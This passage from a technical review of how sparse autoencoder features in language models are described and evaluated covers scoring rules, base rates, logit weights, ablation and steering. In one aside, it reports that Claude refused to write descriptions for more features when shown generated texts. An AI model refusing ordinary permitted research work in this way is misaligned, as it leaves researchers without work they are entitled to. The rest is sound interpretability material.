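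This step cost only about $200 for a million features in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than Llama, wrote descriptions that scored only slightly better, and both models did about as well as a person. A lack of examples is more of a problem. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 features, an average of 15 per cent of the features in each layer never fired on the ten million tokens, so there were no examples from which to describe them. Paulo and colleagues also expect 32 tokens to be too few for features that depend on a longer context.

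### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the oldest scoring rule, simulation, in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2. A model reads the description and predicts an activation s_t for each token t of a passage. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations a_t, where s̄ and ā are the averages:

simulation score = Σ(s_t − s̄)(a_t − ā) / √(Σ(s_t − s̄)² × Σ(a_t − ā)²)

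A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

Detection, one of the alternatives that Paulo and colleagues introduced, asks only for a yes or no about each whole passage. The scoring model sees passages on which the feature fires and passages on which it does not (negatives), and says which are which. A common score is

balanced accuracy = (true-positive rate + true-negative rate) / 2

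The true-positive rate is the share of firing passages that the model labels as firing, and the true-negative rate is the share of non-firing passages that it labels as non-firing. EleutherAI, the research group behind the open-source procedure, used 50 firing and 20 non-firing passages in an early test. A model that labelled every passage as firing would be right 71 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, would be 50 per cent. SAEBench uses the share of correct answers, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), so the mix of passages affects its scores.

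Fuzzing tests whether a description identifies the right tokens. In EleutherAI's version, the feature fires in every passage. Some passages have marks on the tokens where it fires, others have marks on randomly chosen tokens where it does not, and the scoring model classifies each passage's markings as correct or incorrect. The score can again be balanced accuracy.

In generation scoring, a model writes new passages from the description, and the score is the share of those passages on which the feature fires.

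EleutherAI illustrates how descriptions fail with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". "The word 'stop'" is too broad a description, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Suppose that "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a million tokens, 60 times after "don't" and 40 times after "won't". Suppose also that the feature always fires equally strongly, that no 32-token passage contains "stop" twice, and that the scoring model applies each description perfectly. The scores would then be:

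| Test | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all the text | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Simulation, only passages where the feature fires | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Fuzzing on the same passages | 100% | 80% |
| Detection with random negatives | 98.6% | 80% |
| Detection with negatives that all contain "stop" | 50% | 80% |
| Generation, if the writer uses "stop" as ordinary text does | 10% | 100% |

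Across all the text, the narrow description is much better at predicting when the feature fires. But the broad one scores higher in simulation, fuzzing and ordinary detection, because their test passages contain few or no cases of "stop" where the feature doesn't fire. Researchers have usually run simulation on passages where the feature fires, sometimes with a few random ones added, because running it on many passages takes too much compute.

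Generation favours narrow descriptions, because a writer who produces only "don't stop" never reveals that the feature also fires after "won't". It also depends on the skill of the writer. When EleutherAI had a model write ten passages for each of 300 descriptions, many descriptions failed to produce text that fired the feature. Either the model wrote poor examples or the descriptions left out necessary context. (Tian and colleagues avoided the second possibility in their sensitivity test by giving the writer real examples and no description.)

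### Agreement with people and between repeated tests

Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 passages. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Two cheaper methods had much lower correlations. One measures whether a description helps a language model predict the text of passages where the feature fires (0.34), and the other compares numerical representations of the description and the passages (0.32). Scoring 100,000 features with Llama cost an estimated $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing, and $3,600 by simulation. Simulation cost an estimated $18,700 if the model had to predict one token at a time.

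A useful score should also stay roughly the same when one repeats the test. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation:

reliability = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features comes from scoring the same feature again under changed conditions. When the descriptions were reworded without changing their meaning, simulation and detection had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.93 on the two language models studied, while fuzzing had only 0.24 and 0.27. With a new random set of example passages, all three scores were unreliable: simulation's reliability was slightly below zero, detection's was at most 0.18 and fuzzing's at most 0.35. The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores on one draw of passages overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance.

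Fuzzing agreed best with people in one study but was the least reliable method overall in another. Random error limits a score's correlation with anything else to roughly the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.35 would allow a correlation of only about 0.59. Fuzzing was therefore probably more reliable in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, and its quality seems to depend heavily on the set-up. A single score from one draw of passages is weak evidence about a particular feature.

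### Base rates

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to passages with and without the feature, but in ordinary text a typical feature is almost always silent. Suppose that a scoring model predicts 90 per cent of a feature's firings and wrongly predicts a firing on 5 per cent of the other tokens. Its balanced accuracy is (90 + 95)/2 = 92.5 per cent. If the feature has a density of 0.1 per cent, a million tokens of ordinary text give:

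| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts a firing | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Model predicts no firing | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 positive predictions are right, or 1.8 per cent. In general, with density d,

precision = (true-positive rate × d) / (true-positive rate × d + false-positive rate × (1 − d))

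For half of the positive predictions to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.09 per cent. Even if the model makes no mistakes on a test with 100 negatives, the 3/N bound from the discussion of rare features shows only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.09 per cent would require about 3,300 negatives without a mistake.

The problem is smaller when the model judges whole passages, because a feature has many chances to fire in each one. If the 1,000 firings are all in different 32-token passages, the feature fires in 3.2 per cent of passages, and the same error rates give a precision of 37 per cent. But many features fire far less often, and for one that fires on one token in 100,000, precision would be at most 0.6 per cent.

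A balanced test can still show that one description is better than another, or better than none, but not that someone could use the description to find the feature's firings in ordinary text. In the "stop" example, the broad description scores 98.6 per cent on detection, but in ordinary text the feature would fire on only a tenth of the passages that match it.

### Top examples and hard negatives

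The choice of firing passages matters both when writing a description and when testing it. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written from a feature's strongest firings with descriptions written from its whole range of firing strengths. They tested both on 100 firing passages, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 passages where the feature did not fire. Descriptions from the strongest firings were better at rejecting non-firing passages but missed more of the firings, especially weak ones, and scored lower on average. Descriptions from the whole range covered more of the firings, though some were too broad to be informative. Testing only on the strongest firings, as some earlier work did, would not reveal that descriptions written from those firings miss many weaker ones.

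When the negative examples are random passages, a description that is too broad can still score well. For a feature that fires on chess openings, "board games" would score well because almost none of the random passages would be about board games. EleutherAI therefore tried negative passages that activate a different feature with a similar decoder direction. It left these results out of its main comparison because the method did not properly account for similar features that fire together.

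Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead look for sentences on which the feature doesn't fire but that closely resemble ones on which it does. A description that is too broad will wrongly predict that the feature fires on them. They report that existing methods tend to produce descriptions that are too broad and to overlook features that respond to several patterns. They build each description from separate components, so that it can cover more than one pattern, and refine it over repeated rounds with a tree-based procedure. Both changes improved the descriptions.

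*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines several of these precautions. A model writes each description from up to ten of the strongest firings and five from each quarter of the feature's range. The test uses separate articles, with up to 50 firing passages, 50 random negatives and 50 harder negatives, on which a feature with a similar decoder direction fires. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each test the other's descriptions, which makes it less likely that a vague description scores well because the same model wrote and interpreted it.

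### Averages that hide dense features

To judge a whole dictionary, researchers usually average the scores of a random sample of features, which gives every feature equal weight. Smith and colleagues object that an uninterpretable feature that fires constantly then counts no more than one that fires once in a million tokens. They imagine an SAE in which a large majority of the features each detect a specific pair of adjacent tokens, while a minority of dense features alone reconstructs the activation vector. The average score would be excellent even though the dense features would be uninterpretable.

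They recommend also reporting an average weighted by density. If feature i has density d_i and score s_i,

density-weighted score = (d_1·s_1 + … + d_M·s_M) / (d_1 + … + d_M)

When feature scores are weighted by density, the denominator is the L0, so the weighted average is the expected score of a randomly chosen firing. Suppose 99,000 token-pair features each score 0.9 and fire on one token in 100,000, while 1,000 dense features each score 0.1 and fire on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.89 and the weighted average is 0.10.

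The weighting also changed the results for real SAEs. Smith and colleagues trained several designs with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B. They had a model predict each feature's peak strength in each passage and scored the predictions by their rank correlation with the true values. The weighted average score fell as L0 rose for nearly all designs, while the unweighted average showed no clear pattern. Denser features scored lower at every level of sparsity.

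The exceptions were JumpReLU SAEs with an added penalty on squared densities, which removes most of the very dense features. Their weighted scores rose again at high L0, and the researchers could not explain why. The researchers worried that the penalty might split a dense, uninterpretable feature into several less dense ones. Splitting alone would not raise the weighted average, because the new features would together fire as often as the original, but it would make the density histogram look better than it should.

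The weighted average is also biased. Some of the dense features that Sun and colleagues traced to the language model, such as those that affect its uncertainty, are hard to describe from the text on which they fire. The average counts them heavily as failures even if they represent something real. It also depends on relatively few features, so errors in their scores change it a lot.

### Bad descriptions and bad features

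A low score can mean that the description is wrong or that the feature has no clear pattern to describe. Hard negatives can make these two cases harder to tell apart. The Gemma feature that detects words beginning with S does not fire on "short", because another feature has absorbed that case. If "short" appears among the negatives, the description "words beginning with S" scores lower because of a fault in the feature.

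The simplest way to tell an inaccurate description from a feature with no coherent pattern is to read the feature's strongest examples before the description. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAEVerbalizer* for 200 random features of an SAE for Gemma 3 27B, using descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features. For 155 of the features, the strongest examples had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Descriptions were accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5 per cent of the whole sample. These figures suggest that better descriptions alone would not have helped most of these features, though they come from one layer of one model, and a person may overlook a pattern that exists.

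Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual tool for making such diagnoses across a whole dictionary. It sorts features into five categories:

| Category | Where the fault lies | What a reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | Nowhere | The descriptions capture what the examples share |
| Missed syntax | Description | The examples share a surface pattern, such as a word ending, that the descriptions omit |
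| Missed context | Description | The examples share a topic, domain or tone that the descriptions omit |
| Noisy activation | Feature | The examples share no coherent pattern |
| Incoherent splitting | Feature | Two features divide one concept without a clear boundary |

In Kim and colleagues' tool, the user first compares pairs of similar features, because each half of an arbitrarily split concept can look sensible by itself. The user then compares the examples with descriptions from three language models and with three kinds of score. After a person has labelled some features, a classifier labels the rest. In a case study, three experts used the tool on 16,384 features. Kim and colleagues treat agreement between the language models as a sign of reliability, but because models can share a bias, they also check whether the scores agree.

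Some features score poorly only because their descriptions cover the text they fire on rather than their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, an effect that is easy to describe. Its detection score is just 0.6, and the texts on which it fires have no simple pattern.

A high score also does not show that training has found something meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for partly random dictionaries, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

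### Finding the intruder

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) avoids the problem of bad descriptions by testing features without any. It counts a feature as interpretable if a person who has seen some of its firings can recognise others. In the test, a judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. The feature fires in four of them but not in the fifth, the intruder, which is drawn from passages where other features fire. The four firing passages come from the same tenth of the feature's range, and the tokens where it fires are marked. The intruder has a similar number of marks, placed on random tokens. The score is the share of sets in which the judge finds the intruder, averaged over the ten parts of the range. Guessing would score 20 per cent.

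The researchers took the test themselves for 105 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2-135M. They found the intruder 64 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent of the time for the strongest firings. They succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time for a third of the features, and less than 30 per cent of the time for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. This is close to the correlation of 0.87 between two people, although that was measured on only 40 features with three to five sets each. The model's scores were usually slightly lower than people's, so it was probably not relying on patterns too obscure for a person to notice.

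The human intruder scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing but only 0.48 with detection, so fuzzing was closer to human judgement in this study too. This may be partly because fuzzing and the intruder test both mark tokens and put some of the marks in random places.

Paulo and Belrose also used intruders to study magnitude. In a variant of the test, the feature fires in all five passages but much more or less strongly in one of them. If most features only indicated whether a single concept was present, passages with strong and weak firings would look alike and the judge would do no better than chance. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, found a weak firing among very strong ones 51 per cent of the time, but found a very strong firing among weak ones only about 13 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Perhaps the strong firing seemed the clearest example of whatever the others had in common,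 so the model chose a weak one instead.

The intruder test has some of the same weaknesses as detection. The intruder is usually an easy negative, so a judge may identify it from the general topic alone. The other passages are all ones on which the feature fires, so the test cannot show whether the feature misses many cases of a concept. For example, a feature that fires on an arbitrary half of all chess passages could get a perfect score.

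### Reading a feature from its direction

Two methods from 2026 start from a feature's direction instead of collecting passages on which it fires. SAEVerbalizer, which Meng and colleagues developed, trains a language model to describe the direction. It gives the model a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:" and adds the feature's decoder direction v to the activation vectors of the last four tokens:

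h′ = h + α·n·v/‖v‖

Here h is an activation vector at the chosen layer, n is the average length of the four vectors, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The model then completes the prompt. The researchers trained the layers after this point on up to 48,000 features whose Neuronpedia descriptions another model judged coherent and accurate. Once trained, the model can describe a new feature without searching for examples.

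The best version, based on layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, agreed with the Neuronpedia description for 52 per cent of 1,000 features not seen in training. Without training, it agreed for under 2 per cent. Agreement reached 80.5 per cent on a smaller set from the beginning of the dictionary, where Matryoshka training tends to put the most general features. Agreement was much lower for late layers, at 27 per cent for layer 53 with half as much training data. The same model also worked, without further training, on a second layer 16 SAE that has 65,000 features.

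These figures measure agreement between two descriptions, not whether either predicts when the feature fires. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean SAEVerbalizer is wrong. For example, one feature consistently activated most strongly on the word "forever". Neuronpedia described it as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer described it as "forever". The test features had also passed the same kind of filter as the training data, so the results provide little evidence about the many features without a coherent pattern.

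The second method, activation inversion, produces examples instead of a description. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write text that strongly activates a given direction. They first trained it on pairs of directions and matching texts, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

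s(v, x) = the largest value, over the tokens t of text x, of cos(v, h_t(x))

where h_t(x) is the activation vector of the original model at token t. For an SAE feature, v is the encoder direction, because a closer match with it raises the feature's activation. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model, without relying on another model's opinion. A successful text shows one thing that fires the feature, but not what else does.

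De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried this on 512 features of an SAE with 131,000. With eight attempts per feature, at least one text fired the feature 89 per cent of the time. The failures were concentrated among rare features:

| Features, by density | Fired within 8 attempts | Fired within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest quarter | 62% | 76% |
| Second quarter | 97% | 99% |
| Third quarter | 98% | 99% |
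| Densest quarter | 98% | 100% |

On a dictionary of two million features, eight attempts succeeded 18 per cent of the time for the quarter of sampled features that fire least often and 79 per cent for the quarter that fire most often. The researchers suspect that features in the larger dictionary are narrower, but did not test this. Failures were also common for features related to lists and tables. A language model that had seen real examples could write text that made the difficult features fire, so suitable text exists. The researchers conjecture that a direction by itself sometimes leaves out the context in which a feature fires.

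The generated texts were also less useful than real ones for writing descriptions. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote descriptions from 16 examples of each kind and then tested them on real passages. Half of the negatives in this test were near misses, on which the feature was partly activated but stayed below its threshold:

| Source of the examples | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
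|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest firings in real text | 71% | 91% | 81% |
| Texts written to fire the feature | 38% | 99% | 68% |

The generated texts for a feature tend to resemble one another, which may be why the descriptions were too narrow. The comparison somewhat favours real text, because the test passages were also real. Claude also refused to write descriptions for more features when it saw generated texts, so the two rows cover slightly different sets of features.

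How often a feature fires complicates the ranking. For a feature that fires in 1 per cent of passages, these error rates would give the descriptions from real text a precision (the share of predicted firings that are correct) of about 7.5 per cent, and those from generated text about 21 per cent. Both figures would probably be higher on ordinary text, where near misses are less common. The descriptions from generated text would therefore have higher precision despite their lower balanced accuracy, though they would miss more of the feature's firings.

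## Whether a feature predicts and changes the model's output

A feature can be connected with a language model's prediction of a particular next token in three ways. First, the token may tend to follow when the feature fires, which is a correlation in the text. Second, the feature's decoder direction may favour the token, which one can read from the model's weights. Third, changing the feature may change the model's output, which takes an experiment to establish. None of these guarantees the other two.

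### The token that comes next

Suppose that a feature fires 1,000 times in a million tokens and that the next token is "Francisco" on 600 of those occasions (the figures are invented). "Francisco" occurs 800 times in all:

| | "Francisco" comes next | Another token comes next | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Feature does not fire | 200 | 998,800 | 999,000 |
| Total | 800 | 999,200 | 1,000,000 |

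Precision, recall and lift are calculated as they are for concepts, with the next token in place of the concept. Precision is 600/1,000, or 60 per cent, and recall is 600/800, or 75 per cent. The lift is 0.60/0.0008 = 750, so "Francisco" is 750 times as common after a firing as in the text overall.

These figures may show only that the feature fires on the word "San". "Francisco" often follows "San" in English, so any detector of "San" would get a high lift, even if the language model never used it to predict anything. To remove this doubt, one can hold the preceding word fixed and compare the places where the feature fires with those where it does not. Here are two cases that both fit the table above, for a feature that fires only on "San":

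| | Followed by "Francisco" when the feature fires on "San" | Followed by "Francisco" when the feature is silent on "San" |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Case B | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 160 of 3,000 (5%) |

In case A, the feature adds no information beyond the word "San" itself. In case B, it separates the places where "San" is followed by "Francisco" from those where it is followed by "Diego" or "Antonio", so it must reflect something earlier in the text. We could also match the last two or three words, though exact matches soon become scarce. Passing such a test shows only that the activation vector contains useful information about the next token, which the model might not use.

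### Logit weights

The model's weights give more direct evidence. At the end of its computation, a language model rescales the final activation vector h and compares it with a vector u_t for each token t in its vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, a score that the model then converts into a probability. If the rescaling divides h by σ, and we ignore a small correction for the mean,

logit of token t = (u_t · h) / σ

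When feature i fires, it contributes f_i(x)·d_i to the activation vector. If this contribution reaches the end of the model unchanged, and σ stays about the same, it adds

f_i(x) × (u_t · d_i) / σ

to the logit. The quantity u_t · d_i is the feature's logit weight for token t. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logit weights matter, and Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's weights to give them a median of zero. Their SAE reads neurons inside the model, so they first multiply d_i by the weights that carry the neurons' output onwards.

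Suppose a feature fires with a magnitude of 2 and its logit weight for some token, after division by σ, is 1.5. The token's logit rises by 3, which multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20, if the other logits stay the same. A token at 10 per cent probability would rise to 69 per cent, but one at 0.001 per cent would rise only to 0.02 per cent. A feature can therefore have a large logit weight for a token and almost no visible effect, if it fires only where other features make the token very unlikely. Bricken and colleagues list this among the ways logit weights could overstate a feature's role. The weights could also be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, or the fixed σ could be a poor approximation.

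In deeper models, a feature may also affect the output through the layers after the SAE, and the logit weights leave out those effects. The approximation is therefore most reliable near the end of the model, but it can fail even there. For example, the dense nullspace features that Sun and colleagues studied have little direct effect on any token but change the model's confidence through the rescaling.

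### From the weights to the output

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the Arabic-script feature's logit weights fall into two groups. Most tokens have weights near zero, while a much smaller group with much higher weights contains Arabic characters and the partial characters that the model uses to begin them. The separation is less clean for a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. Many base64 tokens also have other uses ("fr" is an abbreviation for French, for example), so boosting them strongly would be more likely to cause errors.

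To test whether the Arabic weights matter in practice, Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero throughout a passage and ran the rest of the model. In one short example where the feature was active on every token, this made the model worse at predicting all the Arabic-script tokens and better at predicting a full stop. In the passages they show, the only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts. The effects were larger where the feature was more active. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the text, and the continuation matched the feature's interpretation.

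Ablation can also change how one judges an apparent false alarm. The DNA feature fires on the characters that introduce a sequence, as in "5'-TCT", although these are not themselves DNA. When Bricken and colleagues turned the feature off, the model predicted the following sequence less well. These activations therefore help the model predict DNA, even though they would count as errors if the feature were judged only as a DNA detector.

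Bricken and colleagues also ran a broader test that went beyond these hand-picked features. They took descriptions that Claude had written from the texts on which features fire and asked a model to use them to guess which tokens each feature promotes. Half of the candidate tokens were among those with the feature's highest logit weights and half were random, so chance was 50 per cent. The guesses were right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons. Because the descriptions were based only on inputs, the result shows that what a feature responds to and what it promotes are often related, at least in a one-layer model. However, it is fairly easy to tell the tokens a feature promotes most from random ones.

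### Features readable from the weights alone

If the weights are informative, we might be able to interpret some features without any text. Liu and Deng (2026) tried this with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. To find the tokens that a feature promotes, they compared its decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to score output tokens. To find the tokens that should make it fire, they compared its encoder direction with the vectors the model uses to represent input tokens.

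They counted a feature as semantic if its list of tokens passed three tests. The top ten tokens had to be spelled alike, the model had to represent them with similar vectors, and the feature's influence had to be concentrated on a few of its top 100 tokens. For instance, one feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest".

Averaged over layers, 24.0 per cent of features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6 per cent in Gemma 2 9B passed on the decoder reading. The share was highest in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was close to zero in the early layers and rose to over 50 per cent in the last. The encoder reading gave the reverse pattern for Llama, with many readable features at the start and almost none after the first third of the model. This suggests that Llama's early features recognise input tokens and its late features predict output tokens. Gemma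 uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, which would explain why its two readings look alike.

The overall percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features automatically pass each test. An eighth would pass all three if the tests were independent, and half would if they were identical. The changes across layers are more informative because their pattern stayed nearly the same when the researchers moved the thresholds. A language model judged the token lists without seeing the classifications, and its judgments agreed closely with them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement).

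Liu and Deng then checked some of the readings by ablation. For 100 semantic features per layer, they found the prompt on which each fired most strongly, removed the feature, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. They compared this with removing a non-semantic feature of similar size that fired at the same position. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 logits for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. The weights therefore identify tokens that these features affect, though the test used only each feature's strongest prompt, where one would expect the largest effect.

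Some of the features that failed the tests write information that the next layer uses to decide which earlier tokens to attend to. Liu and Deng identified such features from the weights too, and removing them changed the attention pattern far more than removing comparison features did. Such a feature may have a precise function that no list of output tokens would reveal.

### Ablation and steering

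Both ablation and steering replace a feature's activation by a chosen value α and leave everything else in the activation vector as it was:

x′ = x + (α − f_i(x))·d_i

Ablation sets α to zero, and steering usually sets it high. In the first section's worked example, x was (2.5, 0.6, 1.0), and feature 1 had an activation of 1.8 and the direction (1, 0, 0). Ablating the feature gives (0.7, 0.6, 1.0), and steering it to 4 gives (4.7, 0.6, 1.0). The formula changes x itself, not the reconstruction x̂. If the model received an edited reconstruction instead, its output would also reflect the SAE's reconstruction error.

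Ablation tests whether the model depends on a feature in text where that feature fires. It can understate the feature's role if other features carry the same information, as several do for Arabic script. Steering tests whether the feature is enough to produce an effect, often in text where it would not normally fire.

Researchers can also ask how widely an ablation disturbs the output. Gao and colleagues expected natural features to affect relatively few predictions. They removed one feature at a time from GPT-2 small and recorded the change in every logit over 16 token positions, less the median change at each position. If these changes are c_1, c_2 and so on,

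effective number of logits affected = (|c_1| + |c_2| + …)² / (c_1² + c_2² + …)

If two logits change by 3 each and the rest don't change, the result is (3 + 3)²/(3² + 3²) = 2. If the two changes are 3 and 1, it falls to (3 + 1)²/(3² + 1²) = 1.6, because the larger change outweighs the smaller one. Dividing the result by the total number of logits gives a share between 0 and 1.

The share was 10 to 14 per cent for SAE features and 60 per cent for single entries of the activation vector, which is close to the 64 per cent (2/π) expected from random changes. SAE features therefore have more concentrated effects, but GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so 10 to 14 per cent is still 5,000 to 7,000 tokens per position. The measure also ignores which tokens change, so an effect on a few unrelated words scores as well as an effect on a few related ones. SAEs with more active features per token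 had more concentrated effects, until the number of active features came close to the size of the activation vector.

### The code-error feature

One of the best-known steering experiments used a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found the feature by giving the model a short Python function with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". The feature fired on the misspelled name. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme code, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. Because it fired on division by zero and invalid function inputs too, the researchers concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code.

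After showing what the feature detects, Templeton and colleagues tested whether it changes the model's output. They gave the model correct code and held the feature at three times its maximum activation, and the model continued with an error message for an error that did not exist. When they gave it the faulty code and held the feature at minus five times its maximum, the model wrote the result that the code would have produced without the mistake. When they then added a prompt for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function correctly, though they note that this depended on the details of the prompt.

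They also steered a feature that fires on functions that add numbers. They asked the model for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. With the feature set to five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. This is more persuasive than if the model had only mentioned addition, because the feature changed the answer as well as the vocabulary. These are still selected examples, so we can't tell from them how often such interventions work.

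### Steering beyond the normal range

No activation in the sample used to find the maximum was three or five times that value, and ReLU prevents negative activations. The later layers therefore receive activation vectors unlike those they normally process, and their response may be weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary text.

The rescaling step shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that the rest of the activation vector has a length of 100, that the feature's direction is at right angles to it, and that the feature's maximum is 20:

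| Feature held at | Share of the rescaled length from the feature | Share from everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Its maximum | 20% | 98% |
| Five times its maximum | 71% | 71% |
| Ten times its maximum | 89% | 45% |

The squares of the shares add up to 1. At ten times the maximum, the contribution of everything else has fallen by more than half, so the model's output may no longer reflect its instructions or the text so far. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes steering as "controlled damage".

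I think strong steering can still be useful evidence. General damage to the model would explain nonsense or repetition, but not a well-formed error message about the code in the prompt. To test for general damage, one can steer unrelated features by amounts that disturb the output equally and check whether they produce the same effect. One can also increase the steering strength gradually from zero. If the effect begins within the feature's normal range, extreme values only make it easier to see.

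Ablation avoids part of the problem because a sparse feature is already zero on most tokens, though the resulting combination of features may still be unusual. Ablating a feature where it naturally fires is better evidence than strong steering that the model uses the feature in ordinary text. Strong steering shows what the direction can produce.

Some features have little effect even at high steering strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested a range of strengths on features already selected for having some effect on the output. It reports that 2.7 per cent of those in layer 20 of Gemma's 9B model did not reach the required response at any strength tested, compared with 46 per cent in layer 36. A failure to steer may therefore mean only that the strength was too low for that layer.

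### Detecting a concept without producing it

A feature that reliably detects a concept may not make the model talk about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2 that fires on the word "primary" and whose top logit weights are for variants of that word. Moderate steering had no visible effect, but stronger steering made Gemma repeat "school", as if "primary" were the previous word and the model were predicting the next one. The feature represents a word in the input, which the model rarely needs to repeat immediately.

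Another feature, from a later layer, has "hair" and its variants as its top tokens. At a suitable strength, it led the model to write about a girl in a crowd who had messy hair. At a higher strength, the model only repeated "hair".

Arad and colleagues turned this difference into two scores. Both use the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights. For the input score, they collect up to 100 texts on which the feature fires strongly and take the token with the highest activation in each:

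input score = (top-activating tokens that are among the 20) / (all top-activating tokens)

For the output score, they steer the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. If its probability is p and its rank is r in a vocabulary of V tokens,

output score = (1 − r/V) × p, minus the same quantity without steering

A token near the top of the ranking with a probability of 0.8 gives a score of about 0.8 if it was previously unlikely. The "hair" feature has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. The "primary" feature has an output score of 0.000005 and an input score of 0.82.

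In a sample of 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the model typically had high input scores, and features in the last third typically had high output scores. Features in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those that did could steer the model in odd ways. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

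Discarding features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of them. The average number of times the 20 tokens appeared in each steered text then rose by about 0.4, from between 0.5 and 0.6. Discarding the same number of features at random brought no significant improvement. But the score and the test both depend on the same 20 tokens, so some agreement between them is expected.

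A description based on the text where a feature fires is therefore often a poor guide to the feature's effect. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared such descriptions with two kinds based on output. One kind used the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights, and the other used the tokens whose logits changed most when the researchers amplified the feature on 32 random prompts.

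The researchers tested each description against both the feature's inputs and its effect on the model's output. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers generated one set of texts while steering the feature and two sets while steering random features. They chose steering strengths that changed the model's next-token probabilities by similar amounts, to control for general damage to the model's output. A judge then picked the set that matched the description, with a one in three chance of guessing correctly.

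Descriptions based on the texts where a feature fires usually did better on the input test, while descriptions based on its outputs usually did better on the output test. On the output test for the main SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right set 49 per cent of the time with descriptions from firing texts and 56.5 per cent with descriptions from logit weights. Combining the sources raised the success rate to about 66 per cent. Many features evidently have no effect that a short description captures, or none that the judge could recognise in short texts.

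Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read both descriptions of 100 features, considering those that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| They are similar | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version of the input one | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

One feature fires on sentences about business and financial competition and promotes words about war. Either description alone would mislead, but together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Every feature in the sample passed both tests, so the share of features whose two descriptions are unrelated may well be higher among all features.

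Output descriptions can even help find inputs that activate features that seem dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features with no recorded firings and tested each on about 1,600 prompts based on the tokens it promotes or suppresses. They got 62 per cent of the features to fire in SAEs on Gemma's main activation vectors, but only 9 per cent in SAEs on one of its components. Most of the features that fired did so on a prompt of only two tokens, starting with the marker that opens every text. This shows that a feature can fire, but not that it plays any part in ordinary text.

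### Steering in AxBench

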